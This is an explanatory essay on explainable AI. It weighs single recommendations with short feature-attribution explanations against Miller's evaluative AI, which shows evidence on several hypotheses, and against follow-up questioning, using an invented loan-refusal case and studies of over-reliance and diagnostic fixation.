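# Evidence on Several Hypotheses and Follow-Up Questions as Alternatives to a Single AI Explanation

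## What a single explanation shows and what it leaves out

An AI decision aid is software that helps a person make a judgement, such as whether to grant a loan or which disease best fits a patient's symptoms. Most of these aids contain a classifier, a model that takes the facts of a case (its inputs, or features) and sorts the case into one of several categories, usually by computing a score for each. The aid turns these scores into a single recommendation, which the person can accept or reject. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make these outputs understandable, and much of its work concerns what explanation should accompany the recommendation. The explanation is often a sentence or two, or a small bar chart, showing the factors that counted most.

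A single explanation names only a few of the factors behind an AI system's output. Some omission is hard to avoid. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) point out that AI decisions often rest on thousands or millions of factors, and that a complete trace of a large neural network's prediction would be far too complex to understand. But whoever chooses which factors to include also, in effect, decides what the reader will think to question.

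### Splitting a score into contributions

Short explanations are usually based on feature attributions, numbers that measure how far each input pushed the model's output up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a common attribution method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, which is the best guess about a case when none of its features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. In most models, the size of a step depends on which features came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

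The numbers then add up exactly:

output = base value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one set of contributions satisfies it along with two other properties: a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. For a linear model with independent inputs, each contribution is the model's weight for that input times the difference between the person's value and the average. If the weight on the ratio of debt to income is −3, the applicant's ratio is 0.5 and the average is 0.2, the ratio contributes −3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.9.

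The starting point, or baseline, does not have to be an average. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions an empty string as a baseline for a model that classifies the sentiment of text. The choice matters because every contribution is measured relative to the baseline.

### A refused loan

Take an invented case. A bank uses an additive model with five inputs and refuses any applicant whose probability of approval comes out below 50%. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, negative values mean less and positive values mean more. The base value is 0. For one applicant the contributions are these:

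| Factor | Contribution to log-odds | Does the explanation name it? | Total without this factor | Approval without this factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.9 | Yes | +0.4 | 60% |
| Short job tenure | −0.8 | Yes | +0.3 | 57% |
| Postcode | −0.7 | No | +0.2 | 55% |
| Income | +1.0 | No | −1.5 | 18% |
| Credit history | +0.9 | No | −1.4 | 20% |

The five numbers total −0.5, which converts to about 38%, so the bank refuses. The applicant gets a short explanation that the main reasons were her level of debt and her short time in her current job.

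Both reasons are true. But without the postcode term, the total is +0.2, about 55%, and the bank lends. The explanation therefore omits a factor whose removal alone reverses the decision. Removing either debt or tenure alone would also reverse it, and tenure, which the explanation includes, differs from postcode by only 0.1.

Omitting the two positive factors misleads in a different way. Debt and tenure alone add up to −1.7, which would mean an approval probability of about 15%. Someone who thought they were the only factors would think the application hopeless, when it was fairly close.

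How much the omission matters depends on what the applicant wants to know. The short explanation is decent advice, because she gets the loan if she brings her debt down to the average and nothing else changes. It is much worse for judging whether the bank treated her properly, since it leaves out the postcode, which she or a regulator might think a bank should not use.

Scoring her "without the postcode" means treating her postcode as though it contributed nothing relative to the baseline, and in an additive model this subtraction is exact. It does not predict what would happen if she moved house, which might also change her job and her debts. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most of them compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the results are causal only under assumptions researchers rarely state.

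Their survey also gives a reason to distrust the ranking itself. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order every time). If this bank's model were more complicated, a different method might well have put postcode second and dropped tenure, and the two-item list would not show that disagreement.

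A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, such as "With average debt, you would have got the loan." *Semantics and explanation* (2020) credits Wachter and colleagues with proposing this approach to give meaningful explanations to people affected by algorithmic decisions. Counterfactual explanations are also selective. The table supports at least three for this applicant, one each for debt, tenure and postcode, so a bank that offers only the debt version leaves out tenure and postcode.

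### How people explain things to each other

Naming two reasons and stopping is an ordinary human habit. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain events, and drew four main findings from them. (Later papers usually date the work to 2019.)

People's explanations are contrastive: someone who asks why P happened nearly always wants to know why P happened rather than Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. In his running example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it is not a beetle. "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a complete answer, although a full account of what makes something a spider would also cover eyes, wings and stingers. The foil is an alternative outcome, whereas a counterfactual in the sense above changes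 an input. Explanations often include both, but a contrastive answer doesn't have to propose any change.

Explanations are also causal, in that statistics alone rarely satisfy anyone. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most students did. Explanations are social too, because an explainer fits the answer to what the listener already knows. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone in a school fight, and they chose different causes depending on whether their listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

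The remaining finding is that people select only a few causes when they explain an event. Miller reports an analysis of a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident. The story's causal chain held over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people asked to explain the accident cite very few. They favour causes that differ between fact and foil, and they prefer deliberate acts to accidents and abnormal causes to normal ones. For example, faulty seals explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle in 1986 better than oxygen in the atmosphere does. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch.

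Designers understandably took this as a model, since machine learning systems have far more features than anyone will read about. Miller notes that researchers were already picking out the important ones, but with little attention to how people choose. Extra detail takes time to read, and it can also change readers' judgments. In one study, participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. The effect disappeared when participants heard that the facts were a random selection, which suggests that people normally assume they are being told things for a reason. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits Miller with bringing these ideas to the AI community's attention, and Weld and Bansal recommend that human preferences like these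 guide which details algorithms leave out.

The loan explanation, however, resembles human explanations mostly in its brevity. It gives the two factors that contributed most to the refusal. A person following Miller's criteria might well have picked the postcode, since it is the unusual one among the reasons for refusal. The foil matters even more. Suppose the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her but lent to a colleague across town with the same debt, tenure, income and credit history. Postcode is then the only correct answer, because debt and tenure are the same for both and can't explain the different outcomes. People work out which foil the questioner has in mind from tone and context, but the designer of a fixed two-line explanation has to guess one foil for all applicants.

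### Omission and falsehood

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people explained a patient's symptoms either by one disease or by several at once. They tended to prefer the single disease even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely, and switched only when it was much more likely. So being short can make an explanation more plausible without making it more accurate.

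Telling the applicant that her income was too low would have been plausible but false, since income was the strongest point in her favour. The explanation "Debt and job tenure counted against you" is true but incomplete. Weld and Bansal reasonably count any simplification as a loss of faithfulness, but incomplete and false explanations need different remedies. A further question can bring out missing information, but it does not help with a false answer if the same unreliable process produces the next one.

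An explanation can create a false belief even when every statement in it is true. Miller draws here on the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims for cooperative conversation include giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners expect speakers to do this, so an applicant who hears two "main reasons" will reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing else of similar weight counted against her.

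Some evidence suggests that people notice when an explanation is incomplete. Miller reports a study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how sound (correct) and how complete the explanations for song recommendations were. Participants liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though they also advised designers not to overwhelm the user. These findings may not carry over to credit decisions, because listeners know their own taste and can notice when an explanation of it leaves something out, while a loan applicant may have no similar way to tell.

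A single explanation can also mislead the person making the decision. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls tools that propose one answer and justify it recommendation-driven decision support, and objects that their explanations give only the evidence for that answer. In the loan case, a bank officer would see the −0.9 and −0.8 but not the +1.9 on the other side. If the officer goes along with the refusal when the applicant would have repaid, that is over-reliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. Disagreeing with the AI when it is right is called under-reliance. A one-sided explanation seems more likely to cause over-reliance, especially since Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Derek Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

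### Two alternatives and three tests

One alternative is to withhold the recommendation. In hypothesis-driven support, the officer would see the evidence for and against lending and decide herself. The best-known version of this approach is Miller's evaluative AI framework.

The other alternative lets people ask about what the first explanation left out. A drill-down is any means of getting more detail, such as a menu, a dashboard or a typed question. A conversational explainer is a system that answers such questions in dialogue. The applicant could ask a conversational explainer whether her postcode had affected the decision.

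Both proposals must pass the same three tests: faithfulness, use and decision quality. The evidence or answers must match what the model computed, so a question about the postcode must return −0.7 rather than a reassuring guess. People must also be able and willing to use them, which is far from certain when the officer has forty files to clear or the applicant has no reason to suspect her postcode. Finally, the bank should refuse fewer people who would have repaid, without lending to more people who would not.

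## The case for a recommendation with one short explanation, or with none

The main argument for a single recommendation is that attention is scarce. A loan officer who spends three extra minutes exploring each of forty files loses two hours, and on most files the extra look will not change her decision. A recommendation with a two-line reason takes seconds to read, so she can save her time for the files where the reason looks odd.

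Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, concedes much of this. He accepts that recommendations narrow the information a person must consider to the most relevant, and that they may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone has time to explore the options and is responsible for the result. He also doubts that it will reduce mental effort, and he asks why people who dismiss recommendations and explanations would pay attention to evidence. He replies that evidence leaves them in control and suits the way they already reason, but this is a prediction rather than a finding. So the attention argument also counts against evidence tables and dialogues, probably more strongly, since both take longer to read than a two-line explanation.

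Sometimes a person may need no explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When this person is unsure, following the AI is the sensible policy, even in the rare case where the AI turns out to be wrong. The usual definition counts following the AI in that case as over-reliance, but Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better than they would.

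Both arguments are weak when the officer isn't told about a decisive factor. A short reason is quick to check, but the officer can only check what it contains. In the loan case, she would confirm that the applicant has high debt and a short job tenure, but she wouldn't learn that the postcode mattered. A good track record has a similar gap, because it shows how often the bank's predictions come true but not which facts the bank should use.

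### How much detail helps

A moderate amount of detail should work best if attention were the only constraint, and Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected that result in their song-recommendation study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They played up to eight songs to each of 17 people without a background in computer science, and gave them printed explanations of why the recommender had picked each song.

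The recommender first looked for artists popular among listeners with similar taste. Then 100 decision trees, flowcharts of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. The researchers varied soundness by showing a sample of the real trees, one simpler tree that approximated them, or a tree with a single feature. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners. The fuller versions also showed the system's confidence, and the fullest included a diagram of the whole process. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting each participant's incorrect statements about the recommender from the correct ones.

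| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst scores, with high perceived effort for little benefit |
| Low | High | Second-best average score and the best perceived return on effort, but the least trust |

The sound but incomplete version, the closest to a selective explanation, did badly. But completeness did not prevent every misunderstanding. All participants had a full list of the features the recommender used, yet every one of them at some point assumed it had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice.

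This is early evidence against short explanations where the aim is understanding, but it comes from four or five people per version. It is also weak evidence about attention, because a researcher asked after every song why the system had chosen it. That gave participants a reason to study the sheets, and a busy officer would not have the same reason. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and colleagues in which users with no direct control over a system had very little interest in explanations of any kind. Nobody in the music study had to make a decision with the AI's help, so it can't show whether better understanding would have led to better choices.

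A newer experiment suggests that how detail is presented matters as much as how much is given. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports a test in which 32 people read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool, either in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps. Those who got the detail in steps wrote the best critiques of the tool and reported about as much mental load as people who read summaries. Detail given all at once did not reliably beat a summary. Users still preferred the summaries, so their preferences are a poor guide to what helps them find faults. With about eight people per version, this is weak evidence, but it favours a short explanation that users can expand for more detail.

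### Fitting the selection to the reader

A designer can also keep an explanation short by choosing the factors that readers consider relevant. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with film reviews. They used a classifier to judge whether each review was positive or negative, and a feature attribution method called LIME to highlight the ten words that most influenced the judgment. In a preliminary round, people marked the words they thought relevant in ten sample reviews. A second, smaller model learned from these marks to grey out highlighted words that readers would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "cast".

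In the first experiment, with 118 people, those who got selective explanations had supplied their own marks. The greying had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, and it left people feeling they had worked harder, probably because of the marking. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and mistakes clustered on two of them. The second experiment, with 161 people, used pooled marks from earlier participants instead. Among people who saw randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. People who saw the original 20 reviews again showed no gain.

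The positive result is encouraging because participants did not just trust the AI less overall. When the AI was right, the published figures imply that they agreed with it about 94% of the time without the greying and about 95% with it. But the researchers had picked reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, while it was right on 85.2% of its full test set. If people behaved the same way at that rate, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%, a gain of three points instead of seven.

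Lai and colleagues also greyed the words out rather than hiding them, partly to preserve information about how the model worked, so the experiment tested emphasis more than omission. It gives no reason to reject evidence tables or dialogues, since a designer could grey out rows of a table in the same way.

The method probably worked because most fluent readers can tell which words show that a critic liked a film. Greying out the rest removed many of the classifier's bad reasons. When the classifier was wrong, the share of highlighted words pointing to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. In lending, the same filter could do harm. Officers who think a postcode has nothing to do with repayment would mark it irrelevant, and the system would fade out the factor that reversed the decision. Lai and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting a different selection for each purpose. An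 auditor would see attributes such as race and anything correlated with them, including postcodes, while an applicant would see what she can change. That works if the bank knows the purpose in advance, but an applicant who does not yet suspect discrimination will get the advice meant for someone who wants to reapply.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, unless the AI draws the route, which anyone can trace in a few seconds.

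Their standard is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A checkable explanation can make this possible even when the AI is poor. For example, an AI might identify 10% of images correctly and a person 80%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

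Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, people had also achieved it with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is suspiciously clean, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. But most of the failures used feature attributions, which would clearly fail in a task like lending, the subject of one of these experiments, because knowing that debt and tenure counted most does not let a loan officer check whether an applicant would repay.

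An evidence table would not help her check the prediction either. Seeing five contributions instead of two would leave the future just as uncertain, and so would discussing them. For predictions of this kind, the verification argument counts against both alternatives as much as against the short explanation.

The alternatives suit other tasks better. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They conjecture that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help, because the person would still have to work out the other two. Drawing the best route to all three would help, and this amounts to showing evidence on every hypothesis. Two of the five successful explanations in their collection were also interactive, although Fok and Weld warn that interaction takes time and can reinforce biases.

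The argument is weakest when it matters how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld rank faithfulness below verifiability for a single decision, because a route drawn through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way. This is reasonable for mazes, but whether the bank treated an applicant properly depends on the factors it actually used. Fok and Weld exclude auditing and legal compliance from their claim, and they allow that an explanation can occasionally help by exposing a fatal flaw, as when a lung cancer classifier points to an artefact outside the lung. Deciding an application by postcode could be such a flaw, and the officer could not notice it from an explanation that left the postcode out.

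### What the explanation adds to the decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Researchers must first specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and a score for each combination of the two. They can then compare people with an ideal decision maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the action with the highest expected score.

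The ideal decision maker gains nothing from an explanation of the usual kind. Write R(…) for the best average score she can reach with the information in brackets:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

The equality holds because software computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so the explanation can't add information about the outcome. It can help people only if they fail to extract everything from the file themselves.

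This limits what any explanation can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of applicants repay, so a bank that lends to everyone makes the right decision 70% of the time, and that perfect use of the files would raise this to 78%. If the officers' unaided decisions already contain enough information to reach 76%, any explanation can add at most two percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating these limits before running a study. The limits can shift if officers know things that are missing from the file.

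Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the model's prediction alone. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Random words carry no information about what the model computed, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanation, perhaps a greater willingness to follow the AI. Fok and Weld count this experiment as a failure because they compared people's accuracy with the AI's, whereas Guo and colleagues compared it with people's accuracy without the explanation.

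In the second experiment, people judged the sentiment of product reviews, and explanations made almost no difference. One version explained both possible labels, much as an evidence table would. Accuracy did not change on book reviews and fell by two points on beer reviews. This counts somewhat against showing both sides, but participants also saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment did not test showing both sides without it.

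The same limit therefore applies to evidence tables and dialogues that only rework the file and the model's output. The result doesn't rule out that they could help imperfect humans, and Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim on these grounds. An explanation that verifies nothing can still be useful if it helps people make better use of what they already know. A loan officer who learns that the postcode tipped the decision toward refusal still can't verify that the applicant will repay, but she may know that the area has changed since the bank collected its data.

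Whether the decision-theoretic argument can handle an omitted factor depends on how decisions are scored. If the bank scores only repayments, a refusal based on a postcode does not lower the score as long as the prediction was good. Hullman also made the argument in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, and one reader objected with a similar case. In it, a loan officer learns that the AI rejected someone because being trans made the applicant's job less secure, and she approves the loan anyway. She may have made a worse decision by the bank's measure, but the reader thought the explanation could still be ethically worthwhile. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the formal problem leaves out something that matters.

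### Testing the system instead of explaining it

The most radical version of this position gives up on explaining individual outputs. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want qualified experts to test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance. They criticize after-the-fact explanations of complex systems such as deep neural networks. The bank's additive model is simple enough that this criticism doesn't apply, but it would apply if the bank switched to a neural network.

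For such systems, the proposal would make both short explanations and most evidence tables unnecessary. It could also detect the hidden influence of a postcode better than either, if the testers looked for it. They could change the postcode on thousands of test applications and count how many decisions changed, without relying on any applicant to become suspicious. A certificate of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, and even after a thorough test, a particular applicant would not know whether a different postcode would have reversed her own refusal.

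Their case against dialogue is less clear. They report Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, in which interactive systems contributed most to people's understanding and were the least used.

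## The case for showing evidence on several hypotheses instead of a recommendation

Miller's main worry is how seeing an answer on the screen affects a person's thinking, so listing every factor behind a recommendation would not satisfy him. He explains this with two imaginary friends who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster always tells you what to do, confident or not, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other idea you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks that today's decision aids work like Bluster and that aids for serious decisions should work more like Prudence.

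### Control and fixation

Suppose a doctor suspects that a mark on a patient's skin is melanoma, and an AI aid recommends a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer. The explanation covers carcinoma, the diagnosis it is meant to justify. A contrastive explanation lets her ask why the answer wasn't melanoma, but it only gives her reasons to prefer carcinoma. She doesn't learn what evidence supports melanoma, and she can't compare melanoma with a third disease. Miller calls this persuasion. It also takes control from the doctor, because the software determines which diagnosis she gets information about.

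Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls the pattern "recommend and defend" and gives another reason to leave people in control. Many human considerations in a decision are hard to encode for a machine, so people need a way to bring them in before there is a conclusion. Koon also expects people to regret a bad outcome less if they could explore their own concerns first. This is plausible, but Koon offers it as a design principle and does not test it.

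Miller's other complaint is fixation, which means looking for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, built a computer model of how this happens to doctors. In the model, the more plausible a doctor finds her leading diagnosis, the less weight she gives to new signs. Contrary signs then do little to lower its plausibility, so it keeps rising and she gives the next sign even less weight. The doctor in the model comes up with the leading diagnosis herself, but Miller claims that a recommendation can also give her one.

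Miller blames fixation for under-reliance too, since someone set on her own answer may reject a correct recommendation. Withholding the recommendation would not help her, because she needs to see the evidence against her own idea. Miller therefore wants the aid to show evidence on both sides as well as to stop giving answers.

### Forming and testing hypotheses

Miller also argues that recommendations disrupt the way people normally reach a judgement. He draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, the process of forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how likely each one is. For example, a doctor notices that a mark has changed colour. She guesses at possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the one that fits best, perhaps only for now. If new evidence turns up, she revises her view.

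The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a similar account called Data/Frame theory. A frame is a person's working explanation of a situation, and the data are what the person observes and infers. Klein's website, under *Data-Frame Theory*, describes making sense of something as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A doctor who suspects melanoma will check whether the edge of the mark is uneven, which she might not have done otherwise, and a smooth edge might make her doubt that it is melanoma. According to Miller, Klein's studies show that experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones and then examine these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

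A doctor wants to know what is causing the patient's symptoms, but an ordinary AI explanation describes what caused the software's output. She has to work out whether the software reasoned well and then what that implies about the patient. With evaluative AI, she is still trying to explain the symptoms, and her hypotheses are still diseases.

It is less clear how well this supports the framework. Miller uses Klein's work to argue that decision aids should not try to override intuition, and he cites a study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition did significantly better than hypothetico-deductive reasoning at diagnosing gastroenterology cases. That finding is awkward for him because hypothetico-deductive reasoning means forming hypotheses and testing them, which is close to what people are meant to do with evaluative AI. He would presumably answer that intuition supplies the candidate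 hypotheses and the evidence then helps people check them.

Describing how experts think also doesn't show that software arranged the same way improves their decisions. In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues judged that their data appeared to support the Data/Frame model and that the model was useful for military purposes, but their report came from Klein's own company and dealt with how people make sense of situations. People without expertise may have few hypotheses to test. A loan applicant knows her own finances well but has little idea what else a bank might count against her application.

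### The framework on a skin lesion

Miller illustrates evaluative AI with a simple prototype screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The doctor has an image, the lesion's location, some notes and seven possible diagnoses. The software puts the likely ones in bold, in this case melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). Miller chose these three for illustration and admits that they would be an unlikely shortlist in practice.

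The doctor picks the hypothesis she wants to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, the evidence for it is the location on the back, the colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding. The evidence against it is the asymmetric shape, the itchiness and the recent change of colour. She can then do the same for melanoma, or for a disease that isn't in bold. She can also ask for the evidence for one disease rather than another, and she can choose any pair because the software doesn't recommend an answer. She makes the final diagnosis, and she can use knowledge that the software lacks. Miller leaves calculating the evidence to existing methods.

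He also sketches variations. The doctor could alter a finding and have the software re-evaluate the case. She could name the evidence she thinks supports her diagnosis, and the software would highlight any other evidence that counts strongly against it. In another version, the software shows no options until she has chosen one, and intervenes only if its own result differs by more than some threshold. This last version comes close to a recommendation, so evaluative AI is better understood as a range of designs than as a strict ban on giving answers.

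In the loan case, the advantage of showing evidence on both hypotheses is that the officer would learn about the postcode without having to suspect it first. But a loan has only two outcomes, so any evidence for lending counts equally against refusing, and she learns nothing new from the second hypothesis. If the screen also shows the five contributions, she can add them up to get −0.5 and work out the recommendation the bank meant to withhold.

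Miller acknowledges that the framework does not help people decide how much each outcome matters. A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor may reasonably order a biopsy even when most of the evidence points to something harmless. The two columns of evidence do not help her decide how much evidence of melanoma is enough to justify one.

### Delaying the answer or leaving it out

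Cognitive forcing, which is closely related to evaluative AI, interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think harder, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

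Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design also showed the AI's confidence. The three cognitive forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or give their own answer first. These designs did not differ significantly, so the figures here combine them.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
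|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy also did not change. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. That loss seems to have roughly offset the gain from relying less on the AI's wrong suggestions.

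Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation, and that the explanation still defends the recommendation once it appears. He also says that these designs give people the explanation while withholding the recommendation. That does not describe the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who withheld both and then showed them together.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, did test an explanation on its own. Their participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, and each fact came up three times: once to find out what people knew already, once with some kind of help, and once more to see whether they had learned it. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

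gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 70% has a gain of 0.4. (If the score falls, the formula divides by the first score instead.)

A recommendation with an explanation helped people with the question in front of them, but they learned no more than they did from hearing only whether their answer was right, even when they answered before seeing the recommendation. In the third experiment, participants saw an explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" and had to work out the answer themselves. Their gain on the immediate question was 0.422, compared with 0.158 with no help, and their gain on the later question was 0.342, compared with 0.138 after hearing only whether they were right. A replication with new participants supported the same conclusions.

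This is the best support in either study for leaving the recommendation out, and it suggests that people think about an explanation when they need it to reach an answer. It does not show that they would catch an AI's mistakes, because the simulated AI was always right. No single experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation. The gains were 0.422 with the explanation alone and 0.341 with both, but they come from different experiments, the first with mostly paid workers and the second with mostly unpaid volunteers. Also, a single fact about avocados nearly gives away the answer, so people did not have to weigh evidence on both sides, as Miller's doctor would.

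### What the anaesthesia residents did

Miller supports two-sided evidence with a study of doctors working without AI, Rudolph's (2003) doctoral dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again*. In his summary, doctors who fixated on an initial option did poorly, those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better, and the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it.

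Rudolph put 39 anaesthesia residents, doctors in advanced specialist training, through a simulated emergency. A 29-year-old woman needed her appendix out, and her blood oxygen was falling although a machine was breathing for her. Asthma, a collapsed lung and several other causes were plausible, but each had some evidence against it. The real cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Morrison and colleagues report how the residents fared, according to the way they approached the problem:

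| Approach | Residents | Fixed the problem | Diagnoses considered (average) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

(Morrison and colleagues also write that nine residents diagnosed the problem correctly, so two of them may have found the cause without fixing it.)

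The results support Miller on the value of testing, but "jumped to a conclusion" poorly describes the successful residents, who considered five diagnoses on average, more than the fixated ones did. They differed most in how far they followed each idea through. The largest group considered the most diagnoses but abandoned them after one or two steps, a habit Rudolph calls diagnostic vagabonding, and none of them fixed the problem. A screen that offers several hypotheses could encourage this habit, especially if moving to the next one takes a single click.

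The successful residents also produced new evidence through treatment, because a treatment that failed to help counted against the diagnosis behind it. Miller's skin-lesion screen, by contrast, only sorts findings already on file. Morrison and colleagues conclude from their computer model that the self-reinforcing confidence behind fixation is also essential to good problem solving, presumably because a doctor has to believe in a diagnosis enough to see its tests through. If so, an aid that keeps every option equally open might remove some of that useful confidence.

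None of this is strong evidence about decision aids. Rudolph derived her categories from the same sessions, which may partly explain why all the successes fall into one category. The residents were also under time pressure, whereas Miller intends evaluative AI for people who have time to explore.

### Choosing what goes on the list

A list of evidence for and against is also selective. Miller accepts this, since he includes selection among the features of human explanation that still apply in his framework. His example has seven findings, which fit easily on a screen. If the bank's model had two hundred inputs instead of five, the officer would see only the top few on each side, and the postcode could be left out again. Readers may also be tempted to count the findings. Basal cell carcinoma has four for it and three against, so a count slightly favors it, but one of the three might outweigh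 all the others.

The shortlist of hypotheses raises a similar problem. Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is within some margin of the most likely one. If the margin is 20 percentage points and the three most likely diagnoses have probabilities of 45%, 35% and 10%, two are highlighted. If the probabilities are 80%, 12% and 5%, only one is highlighted, and the doctor has in effect received a recommendation. In Miller's prototype she can still open the other diseases, but fixation makes her less likely to do so.

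Two-sided evidence does not protect against errors in the model either. If the classifier gets a feature of the lesion wrong, the evidence on both sides will reflect that error. But a list of visible findings has an advantage over a bare answer, because the doctor may still catch the error if she can see that a lesion listed as asymmetric is not.

### Preference and effort

When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would rather have, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. The vote shows which friend sounded better to them, since nobody there had used either kind of aid to make a decision. The choice was also a little loaded, because Bluster gives an opinion even when unsure, and the audience couldn't choose a friend who gives an opinion and admits to doubts.

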